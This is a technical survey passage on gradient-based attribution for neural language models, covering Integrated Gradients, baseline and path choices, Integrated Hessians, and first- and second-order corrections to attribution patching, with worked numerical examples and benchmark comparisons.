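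*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) gives one measure of how far a gradient can be trusted, the norm of the Hessian divided by the norm of the gradient. This ratio bounds the error of the linear approximation relative to the size of the gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found an average ratio of about 10,000 for the ordinary Swin transformer and about 2 for the versions trained to resist adversarial changes. By Taylor's theorem, if the ratio stays at 10,000 as the input moves, the second-order error can equal the largest possible first-order effect after only 0.0002 units. A few extreme images pull that average up, and the bound describes the worst direction, so a typical estimate may be much better. For language models, the most direct measurements of curvature come from work on attribution patching.

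## Integrating gradients along a path from a baseline

The gradient at the input can be zero even when the output depends entirely on a feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x).$$

The output $f(x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. This is called saturation. The feature has already had its full effect, so a small change to it makes no difference. Adding the second-order term doesn't help, because every derivative of $f$ at $x = 2$ is zero. A text classifier can saturate in the same way when a review contains more praise than the model needs for a confident answer.

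### The formula and its completeness check

Sundararajan and colleagues propose Integrated Gradients as the remedy. The path is a straight line from a baseline $x'$, which stands for absent information, to the input $x$, and the score of coordinate $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is ½ and the distance from the baseline is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the change in output.

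This agreement holds in general. As $\alpha$ increases, $F$ changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial F/\partial x_i$, and integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. In a text model, the coordinates are those of the word embeddings, and a word's score is usually the sum of the attributions to its coordinates.

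A computer replaces the integral with a sum:

1. Choose a baseline and a number of steps $m$.
2. Compute the gradient at each point $x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')$, for $k = 1, \dots, m$.
3. Average the gradients and multiply each coordinate by $x_i - x'_i$.
4. Compare the sum of the scores with $F(x) - F(x')$, and increase $m$ if they differ too much.

Ten steps give the saturated example a score of 0.8, and 100 steps give 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of its target, but they used 100 to 1,000 on a translation model because it was highly nonlinear.

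### What the average adds to a single gradient

The two-word classifier for "superb, slow" shows which problems averaging the gradients fixes and which it doesn't. The target is the probability of "positive", which is 0.953 with both words and 0.5 at the baseline, where both word vectors are zero.

| Word | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | Fall in probability when only this word is erased |
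| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| superb | 0.181 | 0.603 | 0.684 |
| slow | −0.045 | −0.151 | −0.029 |
| Sum | 0.136 | 0.453 | 0.655 |

Together, the two words raise the probability by 0.453. The gradient at the input accounts for less than a third of this increase, while Integrated Gradients accounts for all of it because the path passes through the steep part of the probability curve. But the ratio between the two words' scores is still 4 to −1. Because the margin is linear, every gradient along the path points in the same direction, and averaging them changes only the scale. For "slow", the integrated score is further from the effect of erasing the word than the plain gradient score is.

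When the gradient changes direction along the path, averaging it can also change the ranking of the input features. The average includes effects of every order. For example, if $F$ contains the term $x_1^2x_2$ and the baseline is zero, Integrated Gradients attributes two thirds of that term's value to $x_1$ and one third to $x_2$. Multiplying each input by its gradient at the input point alone would attribute twice the term's value to $x_1$ and all of it to $x_2$, for a sum of three times the term's value.

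Completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, which can be divided among the features in many ways. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$. On the straight path $x_1$ is always the smaller, so it receives the whole score of 1 and $x_2$ receives nothing, even though setting $x_2$ to 0 would also reduce the output to 0. A method from economics, which adds the features one at a time and averages their effects over every order, gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between the two results is somewhat subjective.

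Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) turned to axioms because they couldn't find an experiment that separated the faults of an attribution method from the faults of the model, or from the effects of feeding it unusual, altered inputs. They argued that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that always gives equal scores to features with equal values and interchangeable roles. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves four new uniqueness results from different sets of axioms. These theorems establish which method follows from a set of axioms, but not whether a particular baseline suits a particular question.

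### What counts as no word

A black image is a natural baseline for an image classifier, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues use the zero vector. They reason that training tends to leave unimportant words with short embeddings, so a completely unimportant word would have an embedding of length zero. They acknowledge that this baseline is not a valid input to a text model.

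The choice of baseline affects the scores even when the model is linear. In the two-word classifier, Integrated Gradients scores each word by its contribution to the margin minus the baseline embedding's contribution.

| Embedding that stands for "no word" | Score of "superb" | Score of "slow" | Margin with both words replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | +4 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | +3 | −2 | 2 |
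| (0, −1) | +6 | +1 | −4 |

With the last baseline, "slow" appears to support a positive review because it is less negative than the embedding it replaced. The arithmetic is correct in every row, and the scores are complete. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the model's output at the baseline is close to zero, which would rule out the second and third rows. They add that this check isn't sufficient, since an adversarial input can be full of content and still have an output of zero.

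The baseline can also be a padding token, which fills short inputs up to a fixed length, or a mask token. Mask tokens hide words during the training of models such as BERT, which learn to guess the hidden words. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) argues for the mask token. Training doesn't determine where the padding embedding lies, so it could be close to a meaningful word, whereas the mask token has replaced words of every kind. Some models, including GPT-2, have no mask token, and for those the paper uses padding instead.

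Zhang and colleagues try to avoid using a reference token. They use the model's own hidden layer to find similar texts in the dataset, compute gradients for those texts, and raise a word's score if similar words have large gradients there. They say this doesn't violate faithfulness because the model was trained on the same dataset. That defence is weak, because if "battery" matters in most laptop descriptions but the model ignores it in this one, the method will still raise its score.

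### Paths through embeddings that belong to no word

Even with a good baseline, the straight path to a word passes through points that aren't the embedding of any word. The model never met such inputs in training, so its gradients there may have little to do with how it treats language. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, therefore bend the path so that it stays near real words. To explain one word with $m$ points, their method works backwards from the word to the baseline:

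1. Find the words nearest to the current word in embedding space and choose one as an anchor.
2. Keep each coordinate of the anchor that lies between the current word's value and the baseline's. Replace every other coordinate with the current word's value, moved $1/m$ of the way to the baseline.
3. Add the resulting vector to the path, and repeat from the anchor.

Suppose the word is at (4, 8), the baseline is (0, 0), there are four steps and the anchor is (2, 9). The anchor's first coordinate, 2, lies between 0 and 4, so it stays. Its second, 9, is outside the range 0 to 8, so 8 − 8/4 = 6 replaces it, and the path goes through (2, 6). A "greedy" version of the method chooses the anchor that this adjustment moves least. The score is the sum, over all the points, of the gradient times the step to the next point. Because words lie some distance apart, a path that stays near them may have steps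 too long for the sum to approximate the integral well.

Sanyal and Ren tested the method on three sentiment datasets with BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. They measured comprehensiveness, the average fall in the predicted class's probability after removing the 20% of words with the highest scores, and sufficiency, the average fall after keeping only those words. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are better. For DistilBERT on SST2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, the greedy version reduced the average distance between path points and real words from 0.344 to 0.229 and raised comprehensiveness from 0.248 to 0.310.

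They report that their method beat the others on every metric in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, but their tables are less clear-cut. For BERT on SST2, a method that averages gradients at random points between the input and several references had a better sufficiency score (0.333 against 0.374). In the ninth combination, RoBERTa on full-length IMDB reviews, the bent path was much closer to real words (0.484 against 0.708), but comprehensiveness fell from 0.226 to 0.198, so staying near real words evidently doesn't guarantee better attributions.

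### Moving one word at a time

Enguehard saw a different problem with the path. Integrated Gradients moves every word at once, so the intermediate points are sentences in which every word is partway between its baseline and its original embedding, and their meaning may be very different from the original's. Sequential Integrated Gradients moves one word at a time. For word $i$, the baseline $\bar{x}^i$ is the original sentence with only that word masked, and the method integrates gradients along the line from $\bar{x}^i$ to $x$. After doing this for every word, it rescales the scores within the sentence.

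Enguehard followed Sanyal and Ren's experiment but used the mask as the baseline for all the path methods. The table gives comprehensiveness on SST2 from both experiments.

| Method | Baseline | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | padding | 0.248 | 0.222 | 0.237 |
| Discretized (greedy) | padding | 0.310 | 0.218 | 0.292 |
| Integrated Gradients | mask | 0.445 | 0.405 | 0.345 |
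| Discretized (greedy) | mask | 0.384 | 0.263 | 0.287 |
| Sequential | mask | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.392 |

The DistilBERT column allows the fairest comparison between experiments, because gradient times input, which uses neither token, scored 0.112 in both. Changing the baseline improved ordinary Integrated Gradients by far more than bending the path had. It also reversed the ranking, with the straight path now having higher comprehensiveness than the discretized one in all nine combinations when the mask was used. Enguehard concludes that this undermines the case for discrete paths. He also found that coordinates don't need to move steadily towards the baseline, which Sanyal and Ren had required in their second step.

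The sequential method had higher comprehensiveness than Integrated Gradients in seven of the nine combinations. Enguehard attributes the gain to keeping the sentence's meaning intact, but there is a simpler explanation. Completeness applies to each word's own path, so the coordinates of word $i$ add up to

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i).$$

This is the change in output when someone masks word $i$, and two runs of the model give it exactly, without gradients. Rescaling the scores doesn't affect their ranking. For whole words, then, Sequential Integrated Gradients is a slow way to compute the effect of masking one word. With 50 steps per word, Enguehard needed about five days on one graphics card to score 2,000 IMDB reviews for BERT. The method did well on metrics that also mask words. The integral is needed only to divide a word's score among its embedding coordinates.

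His experiment also shows that the completeness check is a poor measure of attribution quality. Increasing the steps from 50 to 250 for ordinary Integrated Gradients on BERT cut the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output from 0.304 to 0.055, while comprehensiveness rose only from 0.345 to 0.352.

In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) propose another curved path near real words and report that it outperforms existing methods on almost all metrics for sentiment and question answering. Given Enguehard's reversal, a gain from a new path is convincing only if it holds for more than one baseline.

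### Tests on language models in 2026

Researchers now also apply Integrated Gradients to the internal components of generative models. Zhang and Wang distinguish two versions. The per-head version moves one attention head's activation between its values on two prompts and leaves the rest alone. By completeness, its score converges to the effect of patching that head. The all-at-once version moves every component together, so each component's score includes its interactions with the others.

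Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so integrating over ten steps for each head separately takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, while integrating over all heads at once takes ten. Patching each head directly would give the exact effect with only 1,024 forward passes, so the per-head integral, like the integral for single words, takes more compute than the exact calculation it approximates.

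Completeness also helps check Zhang and Wang's results. More steps should bring the per-head scores closer to the measured effects, unless the function bends very sharply. On a name-completion task with Pythia-410M, however, the error on the five most influential heads was 17.26% with 10 steps and 18.47% with 35. Most of that error probably comes from something other than coarse steps, such as a mismatch between what the two calculations change.

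*DMDIntel* (2026) compares Integrated Gradients with a new attribution method by replacing the top-scoring tokens with whitespace. On HateXplain, a dataset for detecting hate speech, masking the tokens chosen by Integrated Gradients sharply reduced accuracy. The paper cites the lower recall of Integrated Gradients and criticises it for concentrating on a few toxic keywords and missing words that matter through context. But the model may rely mostly on those keywords, in which case a short list of them would be the faithful explanation and the large fall in accuracy would be expected.

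### What word scores hide about interactions

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between features. The functions compared below show what it misses. Each takes two features and outputs 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

| How the features combine | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | One feature at a time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
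| They add up: $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Both are necessary: $x_1x_2$ | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |
| Either is enough: $\min(1,\ x_1+x_2)$ | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |

Integrated Gradients gives the same scores in all three cases because the features play equal roles, so their scores must be equal, and completeness makes them add up to 1. The scores therefore don't show whether removing one feature would halve the output, reduce it to zero or leave it unchanged.

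The one-at-a-time scores predict the effect of removing a single feature, but in the last row they give each of two redundant words a score of zero, which wrongly suggests that neither contributes to the prediction. Moving one word at a time therefore brings back a form of saturation, which Integrated Gradients avoids by removing both words together.

### Scoring pairs of words

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, recover the missing information by applying Integrated Gradients twice. The score $\mathrm{IG}_i(x)$ is itself a function of the input, so one can ask how much feature $j$ contributed to it. The answer is the pair's score in their method, Integrated Hessians. For two different features it is

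$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 F\big(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

When $i = j$, the score has the same Hessian term plus a first-order term:

$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

The scores $\Gamma_{ij}$ for a fixed $i$ add up to $\mathrm{IG}_i$, and all of them together add up to $F(x)-F(x')$.

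The pair score separates the three functions in the table. It is 0 when the features add up, +0.25 when both are necessary, and about −0.17 when either is enough. The last value requires smoothing the function first, because a piecewise linear function is curved only at its bends and the method would find no interactions in it. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta x})$, a smooth curve that approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the integral). The value −0.17 is the limit of the pair score as $\beta$ grows. The model needs no retraining, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that Integrated Gradients scores for ReLU networks match those for softplus approximations.

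Janizek and colleagues use negation to compare two sentiment classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". A fine-tuned DistilBERT predicts "positive" with 98.2% confidence, and its interaction score for "not" and "bad" is positive, although "bad" is a negative word. A simpler convolutional network predicts "negative" with 97.6% confidence. Its strongest interactions are negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad", and it largely fails to capture the negation. In another sentence, "painfully" has a negative score alone but a large positive interaction with "funny".

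The pair scores can also show saturation. When several negative adjectives describe the same film, each extra one lowers the sentiment by less than it would alone, so the adjectives interact positively with one another. This is the "either is enough" case with the signs reversed.

These sentences are illustrations, and nobody knows the true interactions in the models they come from. The quantitative evidence comes from simulated data with known interactions between ten numerical features. Janizek and colleagues removed interactions in order of their scores and retrained the network each time. In the test they show in most detail, removing the pairs that Integrated Hessians ranked highest increased the error faster than removing the pairs that other methods ranked highest, except for an approximation based on game theory that needs much more computation.

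Single-feature scores also need careful interpretation. Janizek and colleagues interpret $\Gamma_{ii}$ as the main effect of feature $i$ after its interactions with the other features are subtracted. For the product $x_1x_2$, the two pair scores add up to only ½, so each feature keeps a "main effect" of ¼, even though neither affects the product when the other is zero.

### Whether Integrated Hessians under-corrects

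That remaining half explains a disputed claim. Zhang and Wang write that Integrated Hessians captures only half of the second-order effect, because it multiplies $\delta^{\top}H\delta$ by ¼ where a Taylor expansion requires ½. A purely quadratic function provides the cleanest test. Let $f(x) = \frac{1}{2}x^{\top}Hx$ with a baseline of 0, so that the gradient at the point $\alpha\beta x$ is $\alpha\beta Hx$. Since $\alpha\beta$ averages ¼ over the two integrals, the sum of the scores splits into two equal parts:

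$$\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{4}\,x^{\top}Hx}_{\text{Hessian terms}} \;+\; \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{4}\,x^{\top}Hx}_{\text{first-order terms}} \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,x^{\top}Hx.$$

Integrated gradients is a complete method. The supposedly missing half is in the first-order terms, which include second-order effects because they average the gradient along the path as curvature changes it.

Zhang and Wang's coefficient is therefore right for the Hessian terms alone, but their conclusion doesn't hold for the whole method. Their derivation is also hard to follow, because they weight the Hessian at a fraction $t$ of the path by $2t(1-t)$, which integrates to ⅓, and then state an effective coefficient of ¼ without explaining the difference. The correct weight is $-t\ln t$, which integrates to ¼. In Appendix F.2 they use the ¼ again to explain why Integrated Hessians was less accurate than their correction on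 three tasks, but they don't mention the first-order terms there or in the main text.

The deficit Zhang and Wang describe would arise from adding the Hessian terms to the ordinary gradient at the starting point, which gives $\nabla F\cdot\delta + \frac{1}{4}\delta^{\top}H\delta$. This mistake would be easy to make because the finite-sum formula that Janizek and colleagues print for practical use leaves out the first-order term, and only the next sentence explains that the term needs a similar sum. Zhang and Wang's measurements may therefore describe a truncated version of the method. The full version divides a component's overall effect among pairs of features, but there is no reason to use it to estimate the overall effect itself, because it would give the same total as ordinary Integrated Gradients with more computation.

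## Errors of attribution patching and how second-order terms correct them

Testing only the shortlisted components with real patches can't recover a component that attribution patching left off the shortlist, so much of the work on improving the method is about finding effects that the gradient underestimates.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

A shortcut becomes more necessary as models grow. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and each would need its own patch. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two reasons why attribution patching misses important components and proposed a fix for each.

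The first is saturated attention. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can read. Each comparison gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which determine how much the head copies from each position. If only one key changes, the weight of its position depends on its score through the sigmoid function,

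$$\sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},$$

where $s$ is the score minus a constant that depends on the other positions. This curve is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose $s$ is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, and a researcher puts the corrupted key into the clean run. The attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.878. But the slope at $s = 6$ is only 0.0025, so the first-order estimate is −0.020, about 2% of the real change.

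Kramár and colleagues correct this error by recomputing the softmax. They calculate exactly how each changed query or key alters the attention weights, then multiply that change by the gradient with respect to those weights. In the example, this replaces −0.020 with −0.878, and only the effect of the weights on the output is still approximated. Correcting the estimates for all queries and keys takes less computation in total than two forward passes.

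The second problem is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output, through the residual stream, and its indirect effect, through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01 and the component looks negligible.

To prevent this, a procedure called GradDrop repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time. It adds up the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides the sum by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the indirect effect passes through only one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other ten gives 0.01. The final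 score is 1.10/11, or 0.10. It matches the true effect exactly only by coincidence, but the component no longer disappears from the ranking.

Kramár and colleagues call the combination of the two repairs AtP\*. On the Pythia-12B model, recomputing the softmax accounted for most of the improvement for attention components. The evidence for cancellation is weaker. Among the neurons whose ranks GradDrop corrected most, they highlight three whose direct effects were 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effects. The first two are consistent with cancellation between direct and indirect effects, but the third has no direct effect, so something else must have hidden it, perhaps two indirect effects that cancel each other.

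After patching the highest-ranked components, a researcher can check for missed ones by patching random groups of the rest. The results give an upper bound on the probability that a large effect remains undetected.

### Changing the rules of backpropagation

Another approach changes how the backward pass treats particular operations. *RelP* (2025) replaces gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of rules for passing a score backwards through a network. The paper tests RelP and attribution patching against activation patching on 100 name-swap prompts, like the one about John and Mary, in eight models of up to 7 billion parameters. It reports that RelP matches activation patching more closely, particularly in the residual stream and in the outputs of the MLPs, the blocks of neurons that follow attention in each layer.

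The measure of agreement is a correlation, which ignores scale. Estimates that were all half the true effects would still have a correlation of 1 with them. A high correlation is enough for making a shortlist, but it doesn't show that an individual estimate is the right size.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, address a problem they call attention self-repair. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions that contain the same information. If one position's score is removed, the softmax moves its weight to the other, so the head's output stays the same unless both scores are removed.

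The gradient has the same blind spot. Let $\alpha_k$ be the attention weight of position $k$ and $g_k$ the derivative of the target with respect to that weight. The derivative with respect to the score $s_j$ is then

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j \sum_{k\neq j} \alpha_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

If the positions that get most of the attention all contribute equally, the differences $g_j - g_k$ between them are zero, so the sum is nearly zero.

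The method that Edin and colleagues propose, Gradient Interaction Modifications or GIM, makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It recomputes the attention softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads the weights more evenly. With weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and contributions of 1, 1 and 0, the product $\alpha_j\alpha_k$ that determines the first score's gradient is 0.005. At a temperature of 2, the weights become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the product rises to 0.031.
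- It treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant. Otherwise, removing one component makes the normalisation amplify the others, which hides part of the loss.
- It divides the gradient by two wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If $Q = 4X$ and $K = 5X$, then $QK$ is 180 at $X = 3$, but gradient times input gives 360 because it counts $X$ once through $Q$ and again through $K$.

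Edin and colleagues tested GIM on a benchmark for finding circuits, the parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour. The benchmark keeps only the highest-scoring connections and measures how much of the model's performance they recover. GIM averaged 2.13, against 1.56 for the best variant of Integrated Gradients and 0.93 for ordinary attribution patching. On a second measure, which ignores the signs of the scores, GIM performed about as well as that Integrated Gradients variant.

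The softmax temperature change seems to matter least, although it is the one designed to account for self-repair. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, GIM's comprehensiveness for Gemma-2-2B was 0.59. It fell to 0.53 without the temperature change, to 0.37 without the constant scaling factor, and to 0.09 without the division by two.

GIM also differs from activation patching of single components in that it estimates the effect of changing several interacting attention scores together. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that which quantity to estimate depends on the causal question, and that they "naively assumed" every perturbation affects all the interacting scores.

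### The second-order error term

Zhang and Wang keep the single patch as their target and analyse how far the first-order estimate falls from it. Let $a$ be a component's activation in the original run, $\delta$ the change that the patch makes, and $F$ the target. The true effect is $\Delta = F(a+\delta) - F(a)$ and the first-order estimate is $\hat\Delta = \nabla F\cdot\delta$. By the Taylor expansion, the error is

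$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \Phi(\delta),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the target with respect to this activation, and so includes the response of all the layers after it. The remainder $\Phi$ is small if the Hessian changes slowly along the path from $a$ to $a+\delta$. If moving a distance $t$ along that path changes the Hessian by at most $L_3 t$, then

$$|\Phi(\delta)| \le \tfrac{1}{6}L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3.$$

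Halving the patch would therefore reduce the bound on the remainder to an eighth and the second-order term to a quarter. Zhang and Wang estimated $L_3$ from three points on each path, and the resulting bound held for 82% of the cases they checked in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. It can fail because three points may miss where the Hessian changes fastest.

The correction adds half of $\delta^{\top}H\delta$ to the first-order estimate, which takes a second backward pass to compute the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$. The second-order term also gives a reliability score,

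$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2|\hat\Delta|},$$

which is the size of the correction relative to the original estimate. If the estimate is 0.10 and the correction 0.03, the score is 0.3. A score near 1 means that the correction could double the estimate or cancel it.

For large patches, one correction isn't enough. Zhang and Wang's multi-step algorithm applies it repeatedly:

1. Divide $\delta$ into $K$ equal steps and start from the original activation.
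2. At the current point, compute the gradient and the Hessian-vector product for one step.
3. Add the first-order term and half the second-order term to a running total.
4. Move the component forward by one step, and repeat until the total covers the whole patch.

Each step leaves an error of at most $L_3\lVert\delta/K\rVert^3/6$, and the $K$ errors add up to at most $L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3/(6K^2)$. Doubling the number of steps therefore divides the bound by four.

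The saturated attention weight shows both the benefit and the danger. The table gives estimates of how much the weight changes when the score moves from 6 to −2 and when it moves back.

| Estimate | Score falls from 6 to −2 | Score rises from −2 to 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True change | −0.878 | +0.878 |
| First-order | −0.020 | +0.840 |
| One second-order step | −0.098 | +3.399 |
| Five steps | −0.920 | +0.907 |
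| Ten steps | −0.888 | +0.886 |

From the flat end, one second-order step still misses almost 90% of the change. From the other end, the first-order estimate happens to be nearly right, but the second-order correction makes it almost four times too large because the curve bends upwards at −2 and flattens soon afterwards. Five steps come within 5% in both directions, and ten steps reduce the remaining errors to about a quarter of their size.

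### What the correction costs

Correcting each component separately, like running Integrated Gradients on each head, takes more compute than measuring the effect exactly, because each correction needs two backward passes, while a patch needs only one forward pass. The multi-step version takes even more, since five steps need ten backward passes plus new forward passes at the intermediate points.

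In an appendix, Zhang and Wang explain that they save computation by correcting all the components together. They put every component's change into one long vector $\delta$, compute $H\delta$ once, and give each component its own part of the result. But for component $i$, that part is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^{\top}(H\delta)_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^{\top}H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j\neq i}\delta_i^{\top}H_{ij}\,\delta_j.$$

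Only the first term describes a patch of component $i$ alone. The sum contains interactions between $i$ and components that this patch leaves unchanged. For example, let $F = x_1x_2$, with both inputs starting at 0 and a change of 1 to each. Changing either input alone has no effect on $F$, but the combined calculation gives each input a correction of ½. The combined calculation is accurate for single patches only when these interactions are small or cancel out.

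Integrated Gradients can reach the $1/K^2$ rate without second derivatives. If it divides the path into $K$ steps and takes only the gradient at the middle of each, the second-order errors from the two halves of a step cancel. The error bound is then $L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3/(24K^2)$, a quarter of the bound for the multi-step correction. In the example with the falling score, five midpoint gradients give −0.887, which is about as accurate as ten second-order steps. Comparisons between the two methods therefore depend on where along the path Integrated Gradients takes its gradients.

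### Why curvature at the component doesn't predict the error

Zhang and Wang found that correcting attribution patching with only the curvature of a neuron's activation function $f$ made the estimates worse, with errors of more than 750%. This correction estimates the error as $\tfrac{1}{2}f''(z)\delta^2$, where $z$ is the neuron's input and $\delta$ is the change in $z$. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network's output was 2 to 66 times larger than $f''$, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04.

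The chain rule shows what the shortcut omits. If the later layers turn the neuron's output into the target through some function $m$, so that $F = m(f(z))$, then

$$\frac{d^2F}{dz^2} = m'(f(z))\,f''(z) + m''(f(z))\,f'(z)^2.$$

The second term comes from the curvature of the later layers, which $f''$ doesn't describe. The shortcut also omits the factor $m'$, which converts a change in the neuron's output into a change in the target. A neuron can have a strongly curved $f$ but hardly any influence on the answer. The low correlation is therefore only weak evidence against local corrections in general. A more sensible correction would be $m'f''$, which takes no more compute than a gradient.

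Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the downstream network, not from the nonlinearity at the component. This must be true of attention heads when the patch replaces the head's output, because every relevant nonlinear operation comes later. But their results suggest the opposite for neurons. In Pythia-2.8B, they scored neurons before and after the activation function $f$. The two patches have the same true effect, since replacing the input $z$ with $z'$ makes the neuron output $f(z')$. Yet the median error of the first-order estimate was 35.4% before $f$ and 6.2% after it. Only $f$ lies between the two measurements, so it causes most of the error in the estimate made before it.

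The shortcut still fails because $f''(z)$ describes the curve at only one point, and the patch can move $z$ far from that point. Computing $f(z')$ exactly and using the gradient only from there onwards avoids this problem. AtP\* does the same for the softmax. The exact computation is also more accurate than the second-order correction, which only reduced the median error before the activation function from 35.4% to 15.6%.

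### Errors before and after correction

Zhang and Wang tested their corrections on models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1) with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They used the name-swap task, a factual task and a greater-than task. In the factual task, the model predicts the next token in a factual statement. In the greater-than task, it should complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. For these last two tasks, they made the corrupted prompt by putting a random token in the third position.

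Their main measure is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects. The true effects are those measured by activation patching.

| Model and task | First-order | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, name-swap | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, name-swap | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% |
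| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |
| Pythia-410M, name-swap | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |

On the name-swap task, a five-step correction removed more than 80% of the error for GPT-2 and Llama. For Pythia-410M, a one-step correction more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this increase to patches too large for a single Taylor expansion, as with the rising attention score in the example. Someone who applied only the one-step correction could not have detected the increase from the corrected value alone.

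Estimates for the factual tasks stayed poor with every correction. Missing second-order terms can't easily explain the remaining error, because Integrated Gradients, which doesn't use them, gave almost the same results. On Gemma-2-2B, the error was 40.66% with five second-order steps and 40.57% with ten gradient steps. The estimates and the measurement may be changing different things, or the output may change abruptly between the sampled points. The same explanations could apply to the Integrated Gradients error on Pythia-410M, which more steps didn't reduce. Running many more steps on the five worst heads would help distinguish between them.

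These failures are concentrated in the heads with the largest effects. Across all attention heads in Pythia-410M, the median relative error on factual prompts was 4.1%, and one correction reduced it to 1.1%. On the same task, the five heads with the largest effects had an error of 68.65%. The two measures divide by different quantities, but a low median across all heads is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate for the components a researcher is likely to write about.

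The same distinction may explain why GIM's results conflict. On the top-five measure, GIM was significantly worse than attribution patching on 12 of 13 model-task combinations, with an error of 54.71% against 18.07% for GPT-2 on name-swap. In a separate test over Pythia-410M's attention heads, it reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.6%. GIM could improve estimates for the typical head while overstating the most influential ones, as would be expected of a method that estimates joint effects. Zhang and Wang also describe their version of GIM as a change to the softmax and don't mention the method's other two changes.

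The target function also contributes some error. For a sample of neurons in Pythia-410M, the first-order error was 33.3% with the raw logit as the target and 40.9% with the log-probability, which is higher because the final softmax adds curvature. The one-step correction reduced these errors to 9.4% and 15.4%.

In other settings, first-order estimates leave little to correct. Zhang and Wang scored about 2,500 sparse autoencoder features in each of two GPT-2 layers. These features are directions in activation space, learned by a second network, and each is active on few inputs. The first-order estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.9996 in one layer and 0.9999 in the other.

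### Flagging unreliable estimates

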